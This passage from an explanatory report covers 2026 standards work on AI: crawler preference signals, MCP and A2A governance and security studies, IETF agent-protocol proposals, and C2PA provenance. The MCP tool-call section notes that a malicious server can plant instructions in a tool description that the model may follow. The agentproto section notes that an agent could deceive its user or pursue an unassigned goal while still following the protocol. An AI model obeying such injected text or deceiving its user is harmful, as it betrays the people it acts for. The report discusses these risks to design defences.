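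With such a system, a newspaper could admit a search engine it trusts, turn away a training crawler and treat every unsigned crawler with suspicion. An AI company that wanted access would have a reason to sign, just as bulk senders authenticate their mail to reach Gmail inboxes. Network companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic for many sites, could apply the same rule widely and become gatekeepers.

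Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, explains that AIPREF leaves authentication and enforcement to others, but Web Bot Auth takes on only authentication. Web Bot Auth's charter excludes reputation, a vocabulary for a bot's intentions, and ways of telling an unsigned bot from a human visitor. Because of that last exclusion, it does not cover the crawlers most likely to ignore a preference. Blocking also cannot distinguish between purposes when a company uses one crawler for several. A publisher cannot admit Google's crawler for search and block it for Gemini training, because Google separates those uses only after it has collected the page.

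Signing could hurt operators of small crawlers too. If sites begin to reject unsigned requests, a researcher or a volunteer archive will have to manage keys and persuade site owners to accept them, which the largest companies will do easily. Under its charter, the group has to consider the burden on bots and the effects on the openness of the web.

### Adoption before agreement

Springer called the companies' decision to back a draft before the IETF had reviewed it "the antithesis" of the standards process. The draft was an individual submission, one of over a thousand that the IETF receives each year. According to Cooper, the working group had not yet considered it in early November. The group may adopt it, add parts of it to the attachment draft or do neither. Cooper thinks its formal status may hardly matter. If the companies read the signal and enough sites use it, it will become a de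 facto standard.

The companies can reply that the IETF has always valued running code over finished documents. They also relied on the group for the hardest part, the definition of training, which Kelley borrowed. Without the group's nearly two years of open argument, each company would probably have used its own definition, which can go badly, as Do Not Track showed. Participants from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had been active in the group throughout, although OpenAI had contributed little.

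The group agreed on what a training preference means, but the companies bypassed it when they decided which part of the vocabulary to use, in what format and from when. They chose the part that did not affect their search products or AI answers. Before 30 October, publishers could hope to trade agreement on training for progress on answer-time uses. Now that the companies have the training signal they wanted, they have much less to gain from such a bargain.

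Mailbox providers also enforced DMARC before the IETF had finished revising it, but they were imposing rules on senders. These four companies are promising to restrain themselves, and nobody can exclude them if they stop. OpenAI has said it will continue to adapt its practices as discussions evolve.

On 25 November the AIPREF chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, told participants that questions about antitrust law had been increasing and that they would treat sustained argument about it as disruptive (Nottingham (2026), in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*). Their message does not mention Kelley's draft. They referred anyone with a concern to the IETF's lawyers, saying that chairs and participants are not equipped to judge legal claims. This rule is sensible for a technical group and may be the only way to finish the vocabulary. But it also prevents participants from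 debating at length whether a few dominant companies are using the process to protect their position, which may be some publishers' main objection.

Kelley's draft expires on 3 May 2027 unless he revises it. Microsoft should be reading the signal by then, and so should Google if it keeps to its schedule, so the working group may be deciding whether to approve a format that sites already use.

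## MCP and A2A: company formats that became common before any standards body acted

The four companies behind the training signal sent a draft to the IETF on the day they announced it. Anthropic, by contrast, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside tools and data, in November 2024 without taking it to a standards body. Google did the same in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets AI agents hand work to one another. MCP still became a de facto standard, a format established by wide use, whether or not a standards body has approved it. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026), which compares MCP with the internet's protocols, describes it as the predominant protocol for AI agents.

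### A thousand connectors or 110

Suppose ten AI applications each use the same hundred tools, such as calendars, databases and payment services. If every pairing needs its own connector, developers have to write 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, so developers write 10 + 100 = 110 implementations. An eleventh application needs one more implementation instead of a hundred connectors.

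The protocol saves less in practice because few applications use every tool. If each of the ten used only eleven tools, they would need 110 custom connectors, and the protocol would save no work. But a toolmaker cares more about its own share of the work than about the total. With one MCP server, the program that offers its tool to AI applications, it can reach every application that supports MCP, including future ones. Similarly, a developer who adds MCP support to an application can connect it to every tool that has an MCP server, and these benefits create the same kind of market pull that spread HTTP.

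### One tool call

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant for a free meeting room at three o'clock on Thursday, and the office's booking system has an MCP server. The exchange goes like this:

1. The assistant's software sends the server a "tools/list" request, asking what it offers.
2. The server replies with a list of tools. Each has a name, such as "find_room", a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which specifies the inputs the tool accepts.
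3. The software gives these descriptions to the language model along with the worker's question. The model chooses "find_room" and fills in the date and time.
4. The software sends the call to the server.
5. The server searches the bookings and returns the free rooms. The software passes the result to the model, which writes the answer.

The core of the call in step 4 is short:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
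 "params": {"name": "find_room",
            "arguments": {"date": "2026-12-10", "time": "15:00"}}}
```

The assistant's developers don't need to have heard of the booking system, because the model uses the tool's description to determine when to call it. This also creates a risk that ordinary programming interfaces don't have. A malicious server can put instructions to the model in a tool's description, and the model may follow them.

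A2A is for work that another agent does in its own way, perhaps over several days. An agent publishes an "agent card" describing its skills and how to reach it, which other agents use to decide whether to give it a task. The task then moves through states such as submitted, working, completed or failed (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that urgently needs to order ingredients. It uses MCP to read the restaurant's own inventory, and A2A to get quotes from suppliers' agents and track the order.

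### How rivals came to share them

David Soria Parra proposed MCP to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, in the summer of 2024, and the two built it in a few months. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, and developers had published more than 10,000 servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that monthly downloads of the main software kits for building with MCP rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later. Few protocols have grown so fast, though these figures don't count users, since automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

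In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a new fund it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The AAIF is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that the companies "want to make a market here", meaning that they wanted to build something for all of them.

David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, who chairs the foundation's board, credits the move with making closer cooperation possible. His main example in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) is MCP Apps, an extension for showing forms and charts inside a conversation, which OpenAI and Anthropic developed together. Neutral ownership may well have helped with that, but it cannot explain why rivals first adopted MCP, because they did so while Anthropic still owned it.

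Google gave up A2A much sooner, handing it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, two months after publishing it. Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce and others were founding members. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A that August. The first stable version appeared in March 2026, and A2A joined MCP at the AAIF in August. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A, though an organisation can back a protocol without using it. The announcement also includes better evidence of use: Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect to phone assistants this way.

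### Maintainers, proposals and paying members

Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) by writing a Specification Enhancement Proposal. The Core Maintainers, currently six besides the two Lead Maintainers, meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. The Lead Maintainers, each described on the project's governance page by the half-joking open-source title "Benevolent Dictator for Life", can veto any decision.

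The project reserves no seats for companies and treats each maintainer as an individual, but both Lead Maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. The other Core Maintainers include Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Clare Liguori of Amazon, whose appointment the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) announced in April.

Companies can buy influence over the foundation, but not necessarily over the protocol. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's price list, Platinum membership costs $350,000 and guarantees a seat on the governing board, and all eight places are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect representatives to shared seats. The day after the launch, a message in a W3C mailing-list thread with Cornejo described this as "a pay for access model". The board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, while each project keeps "full autonomy" over its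 technical direction, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*. A company that wants to change MCP would therefore do better to send good engineers than to buy a seat, although companies that can afford a seat tend to have good engineers too.

An IETF working group makes decisions more openly than MCP does, because its chair has to find rough consensus among whoever takes part. Anyone may join MCP's discussions too, but its Core Maintainers, chosen by the Lead Maintainers, decide by vote. Outsiders can still win large changes. Google says it led the effort to remove sessions from MCP, the biggest change so far, and it helped found the working group that removed them.

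MCP's process is much faster than the IETF's. Its maintainers released five versions of the specification between November 2024 and July 2026, while QUIC took four and a half years to become an RFC. A small group that can settle disagreements by vote doesn't have to keep discussing them until objectors have no new arguments.

The IETF and MCP also treat patents differently. IETF participants must disclose any patents they know that they or their employers hold on what they contribute, and a working group can take the licensing terms into account, but the IETF does not force anyone to license a patent for free. MCP takes contributions to its specification under the Apache 2.0 licence, in which contributors grant free use of any patent that their contribution necessarily infringes. This is a stronger promise, but it binds only contributors. Apache 2.0 is also a software licence, so it may give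 less certain protection to someone who writes a new program from the specification alone.

MCP's weakest point is its appeals process. An IETF participant who thinks a chair has misjudged consensus can appeal to the Area Director, then to the IESG and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. According to a copy of the Model Context Protocol project's rules, when an MCP working group closes a proposal, its author may appeal to the Core Maintainers, but the Lead Maintainers above them have final authority. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, although two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the Linux Foundation's project company must approve any change.

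The licence lets anyone who loses an argument copy the specification and develop a rival version. But the first to switch would lose interoperability with everyone who stayed with the original, which weakens this check on the maintainers.

### The July 2026 revision

Before July 2026, an application connecting to a remote MCP server began with a handshake that set the protocol version and listed the features each side supported. The server could then issue a session ID, which the application had to include in every later request.

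Sessions cause trouble for large services, which run many copies of a server and use a load balancer to spread requests among them. If copy A issued the session number and the next request reaches copy B, the request fails unless B can look up A's record of the session. Operators had to send each user back to the same copy or keep a database of sessions that all the copies could read.

The version dated 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and the sessions. Each request now carries the protocol version and a description of the application, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a server needs to keep track of a shopping basket, for example, it returns a basket number in a tool's result, and the model includes that number in its next call. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes the change as one of those developers had requested most often.

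Large operators benefited at once. GitHub removed the session database it had written to at each handshake and read at every request. Supabase, a database company, already ran its server without sessions, so its tools had never been able to pause and ask the user to confirm an action, such as deleting data, until the new version made that possible. Both examples come from the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, which focuses on satisfied companies, but the benefits are specific and follow directly from the design.

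The change caused problems for people whose software depended on the old version. Many applications still use 2025 software kits, either because a company has fixed the version in a working product or because nobody has updated an internal tool. These applications support only the old handshake, so a server that supports only the new version rejects them. Tiwari (2026), in *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec*, a guide from a company that sells MCP testing tools, reports that this was the problem people were running into four months after the release. Tiwari advises public servers to support both versions until the old traffic has almost disappeared. The main kits make that fairly easy, and GitHub told server authors that most of them did not need to change anything. But developers who had kept baskets or open files in a session had to rewrite that part, and those who had built on an experimental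 feature for long-running tasks had to move to its replacement.

The IETF group that revised DMARC took more than seven years, and existing DMARC records kept working. MCP's maintainers took eight months, including a ten-week trial period, and broke the old handshake. Neither pace is clearly right in general. A server operator with millions of users gained a lot from getting the change in 2026 rather than 2032, while someone running one small server for a few colleagues had to migrate and gained little.

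The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) promised that breaking changes would not be the norm. Under a new policy, maintainers must wait at least twelve months between deciding to retire a feature and removing it. Sessions did not get that notice because the release that introduced the policy also removed them.

### Authorisation rules and the servers that lack them

MCP's first version was mainly for servers running on the user's own computer, and it did not require a login. Once people began putting servers on the internet, the maintainers added rules based on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to their account at another without sharing a password. The table shows what each version added. Most of its information comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

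| Version | Authorisation rules for remote servers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None required |
| March 2025 | OAuth becomes the framework for logins over the web |
| June 2025 | Servers must check that an access token was meant for them |
| November 2025 | A new preferred way for applications to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Applications must check which login service has answered them |

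Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for MCP servers and confirmed that 7,973 were live. About 41% let anyone use their tools without a login, 29% relied on a fixed key or token, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal system that exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

The researchers tested 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in how each used OAuth, 325 flaws in total. They tested only servers that outsiders could test, so the result may not hold for those behind strict company controls. The most common flaws, found in 97% of the tested servers, involved a procedure that lets an unknown application register itself. The March 2025 version had recommended that procedure, and the July 2026 version began to retire it.

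*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a smaller study, tested the tools as well as the logins of 414 live servers in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Of these servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger sample, though both figures include servers that may use some other protection. Of 464 servers that Padilla had confirmed in one round, 41.6% were gone three days later, which suggests that many were experiments.

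Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined code instead of live servers. In August 2026, the public MCP registry, a directory where developers list their servers, had 21,643 entries. Kraishan's software scanned the code of 14,353 and flagged 11.1% of them for a serious weakness. After checking a sample by hand and removing the expected false alarms, Kraishan estimated a lower bound of about 7.6%.

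Kraishan was more worried about servers that change after people have installed them. Among servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2% had moved to a different host. Most of these changes are presumably innocent. But the registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so a user who approved a harmless tool can't tell from the registry whether its description has since changed.

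Padilla points out that MCP's specification makes authorisation optional, and that a server that only reports the weather has little to protect. A server without a login can therefore still comply with the specification, which makes enforcement harder than it was for HTTPS. Chrome can warn about every site without encryption, but an AI application that refused every server without a login would block harmless weather servers as well as those exposing customer records, and it can't reliably tell them apart. It could more easily insist on correct OAuth where a server offers it, or ask users to approve a tool again when its description changes.

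MCP still lacks some rules. Its authorisation relies on a person approving access in a browser, but more and more requests come from agents working when no user is present. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists a standard way to recognise such agents as work still to be done.

### OpenAI's programming interface

A format that other companies have copied is hard to get rid of, though not every format that spreads early lasts. In March 2023 OpenAI released the programming interface now called Chat Completions, through which developers send messages to its models. Rival companies and makers of software for running open-weight models copied the format, so a developer could often switch models by changing a web address, a key and a model name. Google added a compatible interface for Gemini in November 2024. OpenAI released a successor in March 2025 and recommended it for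 new projects, but promised to keep supporting Chat Completions.

OpenAI also launched a plugin format in March 2023 to connect ChatGPT to outside services, much the same problem MCP later addressed. Although OpenAI had the most popular chatbot, it shut plugins down after about a year. Outside developers never came to depend on plugins as much as on Chat Completions, which thousands of their programs used. Two formats from one company are thin evidence that formats last when many programs depend on them, but they fit what happened with MCP, whose maintainers could remove sessions but could not make the old applications go away.

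### Standardising late or early

The best argument for waiting is that nobody knew in 2024 what agents would need. MCP's designers misjudged sessions, and they had to redesign the feature for long-running tasks once people started using it seriously. A formal standard written then would probably have contained the same mistakes and taken longer to correct. Waiting also lets the market reject a bad design easily, as Nottingham argues.

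People who want standards work to start earlier can point to the same episode. Engineers had known for decades that web services are easier to run when each request stands alone, and a working group of such engineers might well have objected to sessions before thousands of servers depended on them. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an opinion piece on the IETF's blog, argues that a standards organisation combines many people's views and that its work usually reaches far more users than one vendor's. MCP is a counterexample on reach, since it became common as one company's format. The argument about views is stronger, because a company that designs a protocol for its own product will tend to see its own problems first.

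The evidence for starting early on security is mixed, even though security looks like the clearest case for it. MCP's first OAuth rules came only four months after its launch, when it had far fewer servers than it does now, yet about two in five servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample still had no login. Earlier rules might have produced better OAuth, but they would not have made hobby developers add a login that the rules left optional.

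A middle course is for a company's format to spread first and become more formal as more people depend on it. IETF participants have proposed work that would sit beneath MCP and A2A instead of replacing them. MCP's maintainers, meanwhile, have been slowing their own process. They now require a matching conformance test before a proposal becomes final, which is more than the IETF asks of a Proposed Standard. In November 2026 they also moved to two releases a year, with no new features in the two and a half months before each one (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*). The next version is due on 30 March 2027, and any proposal that isn't ready will have to wait for a later one.

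## The IETF and W3C attempts to standardise agent communication

On 23 July 2026, people at an IETF meeting in Vienna debated whether to write a new session protocol for AI agents, five days before MCP's maintainers removed sessions from their own protocol. The proponents wanted a common layer beneath MCP, A2A and other company formats. In shows of hands, most people thought the IETF was the right place for the work, but they rejected the proposed scope, and only 42 said they would implement the result.

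### From CATALIST to agentproto

The idea was about a year old by then, and its supporters had held informal side meetings at two IETF meetings in 2025. In January 2026, Raggett of the W3C summarised their plan as three documents: a framework, a session protocol, and a protocol for agents to collaborate on tasks, with A2A as its likely starting point.

In March the IETF held a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session called CATALIST in Shenzhen. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026), the session was meant to survey work on agents inside and outside the IETF and identify what the IETF could take on, without forming a working group. There Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues outlined, in *AI Protocols* (2026), a group that would also work on human approval and on access tokens that grant limited permissions.

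By June the plan had a new name, agentproto, and competed less directly with the existing formats. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), the request for a second BoF, kept the framework and the session protocol but dropped the separate collaboration protocol. Most of the nine proponents worked for companies that build or run networks, such as Cisco, Nokia, Huawei and China Mobile. The meeting's records list none of them as an employee of Anthropic, which created MCP, or Google, which created A2A.

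### Cancelling the hotel and keeping the flight

The proponents used a business trip to explain the session protocol. In a simple version, a traveller asks an assistant by voice to book the trip. The assistant assigns the flight booking to one agent and the hotel booking to another, and the hotel agent passes the payment to a third. The traveller then asks to cancel the hotel but keep the flight.

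The cancellation has to reach the payment agent, which the assistant has never dealt with, preferably before the payment goes through. If one of the agents is sending a large file, the cancellation should not have to wait for the transfer to finish. The flight agent should continue its work without interruption.

The IETF presentation slides *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) argue that existing protocols can't support agent communication adequately. HTTP treats each request separately. WebSocket, which keeps a connection open between two programs, can't prioritise one message over another or close only part of the connection. Media over QUIC, an IETF protocol for live audio and video, is more promising, but it "doesn't know what an agent is".

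The new protocol would sit between MCP or A2A and the transport protocol that carries the data. One presentation proposed a tree of sessions, with a trip at the top, its flight and hotel as separate branches, and the payment under the hotel. Cancelling the hotel branch would stop the payment without affecting the flight. The protocol would also help a crashed agent recover its context, the accumulated information about what it was doing and for whom.

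### What the room supported

The attendance list published by the IETF has 368 names. About 200 people answered most of the chairs' questions, according to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), which are still a draft:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
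| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, based on this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Will you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Will you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The chairs used these to gauge opinion, not as binding votes, and took the questions to a mailing list, where the IETF confirms consensus.

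Many people evidently wanted a working group but expected it to do something different from what the charter proposed. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete", since someone might answer no because something was missing. Several speakers asked for a smaller scope, while others wanted to add topics such as how to revoke an agent's access.

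Forty-two is a fair number of willing implementers, but the show of hands did not record their employers, and several may have worked for the same company. If none of them developed popular AI assistants, a toolmaker would gain little by following them.

*IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026), an article on a news site that calls its writers "minds", reports that the IETF had chartered agentproto, but also says that the charter still needed rewriting and IESG review. The draft minutes record only support for forming a group, which cannot start until the IESG approves its charter.

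*Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the charter the IESG approved in October for a related IETF group, gives agentproto as an example of a working group to coordinate with. The IETF's agenda for a November session on auditing agents lists it under related work. These mentions may refer to an existing group or to one that was expected to form, so agentproto's status after the November meeting, IETF 127, remains uncertain.

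### Three objections to a session protocol

MCP and A2A already handle sessions and context at scale, and Santosh Pallagatti asked why their developers would rebuild them on a new IETF layer. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A gives agents a shared context identifier and task identifiers over HTTP. If all the agents in the trip example used A2A, they could presumably use those identifiers to cancel the right booking.

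The proponents answered that each format has its own way of managing context, so developers have to write extra code to connect them. Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own transport. Brian Trammell suggested giving the IETF the much smaller job of defining what a context identifier means, so that A2A and other formats could use it.

MCP's decision to drop sessions made a new session layer harder to justify, and one participant asked how such a layer would work with MCP. Jonathan Rosenberg replied that MCP's difficulties were evidence for a new protocol, which could provide sessions and still let operators spread the work over many servers. He may be right, but operators who have just removed a session database will want to see the new protocol working. MCP's developers were at least willing to talk, since one of them had proposed a change to agentproto's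 charter.

Other critics thought applications should handle the problem. Nottingham asked why a protocol would manage context better than the agents' own software. Richard Barnes asked for an example of such a session layer in a less dynamic setting. The closest example raised was SIP, which sets up internet phone calls. But Ted Hardie noted that SIP does most of this work at the start of a call, whereas agents may join and leave throughout a task.

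Hardie also gave what seems the best reply to these critics. He thought the group should focus on passing context between several parties across trust boundaries, such as those between companies. The assistant's software can manage its own records of the trip, but it can't control what the hotel's agent passes to the payment company. Those two need an agreed format even if everything else stays inside the applications.

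Agents also have to pass authority to one another. Suppose the traveller lets the assistant spend $800. The assistant might let the hotel agent spend $500 of that, and the payment company would need to confirm the limit without learning everything else about the trip. Stephen Farrell objected that the authorisation information was very complicated and that nobody had produced a proof of concept for handling it safely. He suggested waiting for a proof of concept and then deciding which gaps the IETF should fill.

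Suresh Krishnan of Cisco answered that the IETF's OAuth group would do the work on authorisation. But Kathleen Moriarty said OAuth had turned out not to fit, although people had proposed ways forward. Cullen Jennings, also of Cisco, conceded that some uses might have no reasonably secure solution today, and saw the IETF's rigour about security as a reason to do the work there. This is a good argument for choosing the IETF over a less careful venue, but it doesn't address Farrell's point about timing. If the session protocol spread before anyone had solved authorisation, agents could more easily pass on powers that nobody could properly limit.

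### Agent behaviour out of scope

The draft charter excluded "AI agent behavioral security" (for example, preventing hallucinations) and any standard for how agents behave, make decisions or plan. Altanai Bisht objected to the blanket exclusion. Bisht wanted a protocol to carry audit signals so that applications could detect misuse such as fake calls, but did not expect it to solve deepfakes.

The charter did allow for one safeguard, requiring the user to confirm an action. For example, an agent might need the user's confirmation before paying for a non-refundable room, and the payment company could refuse to proceed without it. But the payment company couldn't tell whether the agent had described the room honestly. An agent could deceive its user, or pursue a goal that nobody had given it, and still follow the protocol, just as a scammer's email can pass DMARC.

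The exclusion makes sense for a group of protocol engineers, since they can learn very little about a model from the format of its messages. It also means that agentproto could succeed completely without setting any norms for what agents should refuse to do. It would contribute to safety indirectly, through confirmations and through identities that let a service block one agent without blocking its user.

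### Finding agents by name

A narrower proposal, DAWN, did become a working group. It deals with how one agent finds another before they communicate. At its BoF in Vienna, two days before agentproto's, the name stood for "Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities", and participants disagreed about how much discovery should cover.

The most ambitious version of discovery would have answered questions such as who on the internet can translate French into English. Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet unsolvable, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). The narrowest version would have answered questions such as "Can anyone here print a PDF?", which Benjamin Schwartz thought existing standards for finding printers might already answer. Eric Rescorla, another participant, complained that the group planned to solve the easy problem and had no plan for anything difficult.

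The responsible Area Director, Éric Vyncke, ended the session unsure whether it would lead to a charter. APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reported enough support to continue in *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026). By 22 October the IESG had approved a much narrower group called "Discovery of Agents With Names". A client will be able to ask for all the agents in a shop, in its own organisation or at a known partner such as example.org, and will receive basic facts such as how to reach each agent and which protocol it uses. Searching the wider internet and ranking results are out of scope.

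The group's work also excludes judging whether an agent deserves trust. Usama Sardar had objected to this in July, because a search of the whole internet would turn up some malicious agents. Limiting discovery to known places makes the omission easier to defend, but a shop's own agent could still mislead its customers. The group will protect the information from tampering, but this won't ensure that the information is true, just as HTTPS protects a web page without checking its claims.

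### Tracing what an agent did

If an agent causes harm, someone has to work out who authorised it and what it did. The *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting* record that participants in March identified gaps in access control and in the continuous monitoring of agents. In November, a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session at IETF 127 in San Francisco, called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability), took up the problem of tracing delegated actions.

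The agenda included a draft charter, distinguished auditing from ordinary logging, and gave examples from individual users and from companies whose agents set up cloud services. In the trip example, a useful audit trail would show that the traveller set an $800 limit, that the assistant passed on $500 of it, and which agent spent $700 on a room. Without that trail, each company could produce its own log and blame the next company.

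Auditing may need to record more than which software made a request. At the agentproto session, Naveed Ihsanullah observed that sessions end and credentials expire, and that auditing is worthwhile only if it can identify who was responsible for the agent. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the proposed framework would address who owns an agent, and said the American Bar Association was interested in the question because of legal liability. A court could use a reliable record to decide who must pay damages, which would give companies a reason to control their agents even if no protocol described good behaviour.

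Tracing can also compromise privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. Browsing records might show only visits to airline websites, but the agent's instructions contain both the medical condition and the interview plans. No company in the chain needs to know all of this, and Flanagan worries that identifiers meant to establish trust will let companies piece it together. An audit standard would therefore have to limit who can read each part of the record, which is harder than specifying what to record.

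### W3C community groups and NIST

Work on agents at the W3C takes place in community groups, which anyone can start with a little support and whose reports are not W3C standards. The AI Agent Protocol Community Group aims to develop protocols for agents to discover, identify and collaborate with one another across the web. The Semantic Agent Communication Community Group has drafted a charter to define shared meanings for concepts such as delegation and intent. For instance, if one company's agent says it has permission to "arrange" a trip, another company's agent should be able to tell whether that includes paying for it.

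Flanagan compared the AI work at the IETF and the W3C and found less direct duplication than one might expect, but the overlap on agents looks considerable. Discovery, delegation and identity each appear in the plans of the W3C groups and of at least one IETF group. Competing drafts do little harm at this stage, but developers will have little reason to choose any of them if MCP and A2A meet their needs first.

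The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST is a government agency but not a regulator, so it cannot penalise a company for ignoring its guidance. It could still have more influence than a W3C community group if federal agencies wrote its guidance into their contracts, as they can with other consensus standards.

### AI-written drafts and messages

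The people trying to write standards for AI agents are also having trouble with AI in their own meetings and mailing lists. Nottingham warned in a talk at the July meeting, *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, that AI-generated drafts and long AI-assisted messages were flooding IETF groups. Some participants appeared to be bots with little or no human supervision. Writing a draft no longer takes enough effort to show that its author is serious.

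Nottingham also thinks AI can help busy engineers catch up on a group's discussions and let people contribute in a second language. One of agentproto's chairs used Claude to compile draft minutes from human notes, the chat record and the slides, and left them for people to correct. This is a sensible use of AI, but it means participants may learn from a model's summary what people at the meeting thought.

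Rough consensus offers some protection against mass machine-written support, because chairs are not supposed to decide by counting supporters. But a bot can also write objections faster than volunteers can answer them, which could make "consensus by exhaustion" much easier to achieve. Running code may also become weaker evidence that a specification is clear. If two teams ask the same model to implement it, both programs may share the same misreading of an ambiguous sentence and still work together.

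Nottingham has released tools that let an AI assistant search IETF records and teach it the community's customs, such as keeping messages short, citing real sources and leaving settled questions alone. A person must send each message and be able to defend it. The tools will mostly help people who already want to behave well, and Nottingham doubts that the tools are enough.

Nottingham raises the other remedies mainly as questions. He asks whether the IETF should treat it as disruptive conduct to point a model at a mailing list and have it argue, and whether it is unprofessional to ignore someone because they seem to be a bot. A rule requiring people to disclose their use of AI would be hard to enforce, and he asks whether it would be worth the effort. One W3C community group has gone further and banned non-human agents from its mailing list, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07*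 (2026), and the W3C itself was developing a policy on language models.

Nottingham also suggests giving drafts little weight until a group has agreed on the use cases. This looks more practical because nobody has to determine who or what wrote a draft, and there would be no advantage in submitting a flood of early drafts. The AUDIT session similarly barred presentations of draft solutions. Nottingham asks whether the IETF should reconsider how easy it is to take part. Making participation harder would deter some bots and careless contributors, but it could also keep out newcomers and people who rely on AI translation.

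## C2PA: a provenance format for AI-generated media

People can rarely prove from the text that a bot wrote an IETF draft, and realistic AI-generated pictures and videos pose the same problem on a much larger scale. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, tries to avoid this guesswork by having cameras and software record a file's origin when they create it. Many AI tools now attach these records, which C2PA calls Content Credentials. But the large social media platforms remove most of the records and label only some of the files that carried them.

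### A signed history of a file

C2PA grew out of two earlier projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, from the BBC and Microsoft. It uses a manifest, a set of statements about a file, such as when and where it was made, with what tool, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. The software that makes the file also computes a hash, a short code that changes if the contents change. It puts the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest with a private key.

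To check the record, another program recomputes the picture's hash, verifies the signature and looks for the signer's certificate issuer on a list that C2PA maintains, much as a browser does for a website. If someone has altered the picture, the new hash won't match the recorded one.

A valid result means that a recognised signer made these statements about this file. C2PA acknowledges that the statements may still be false. For example, a camera can validly sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this by checking that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject.

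### From generator to social media feed

Suppose an illustrator uses an AI tool to make a picture of a flooded street. The tool signs a manifest that identifies the picture as AI-generated. The illustrator then brightens it in an editing program that supports C2PA. The program signs a new manifest that describes the change and includes the earlier manifest as an "ingredient". The new file doesn't contain the original picture, so a viewer can't recheck the hash in the earlier manifest, but the editing program checked it and recorded the result.

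The publisher puts the cover online. A stranger crops out the title and posts the picture as a photograph of a flood that happened that morning. The record can disappear at any of these stages:

| Stage | How the record survives | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The AI tool signs a manifest | The tool doesn't add one |
| Editing | The program adds its own manifest | A program without C2PA support drops the manifest or leaves one that no longer matches |
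| Copying | The stranger saves the original file | The stranger takes a screenshot, which creates a new file |
| Upload | The platform keeps the manifest | The platform re-encodes the picture and discards the manifest |
| Display | The platform shows a label | The platform reads the manifest but shows nothing |

A platform can read the manifest before discarding it, so a picture may have a label on the site even though a downloaded copy has no manifest. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the manifest online, where software can find it using a fingerprint of the picture or an invisible watermark.

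### Watermarks such as SynthID

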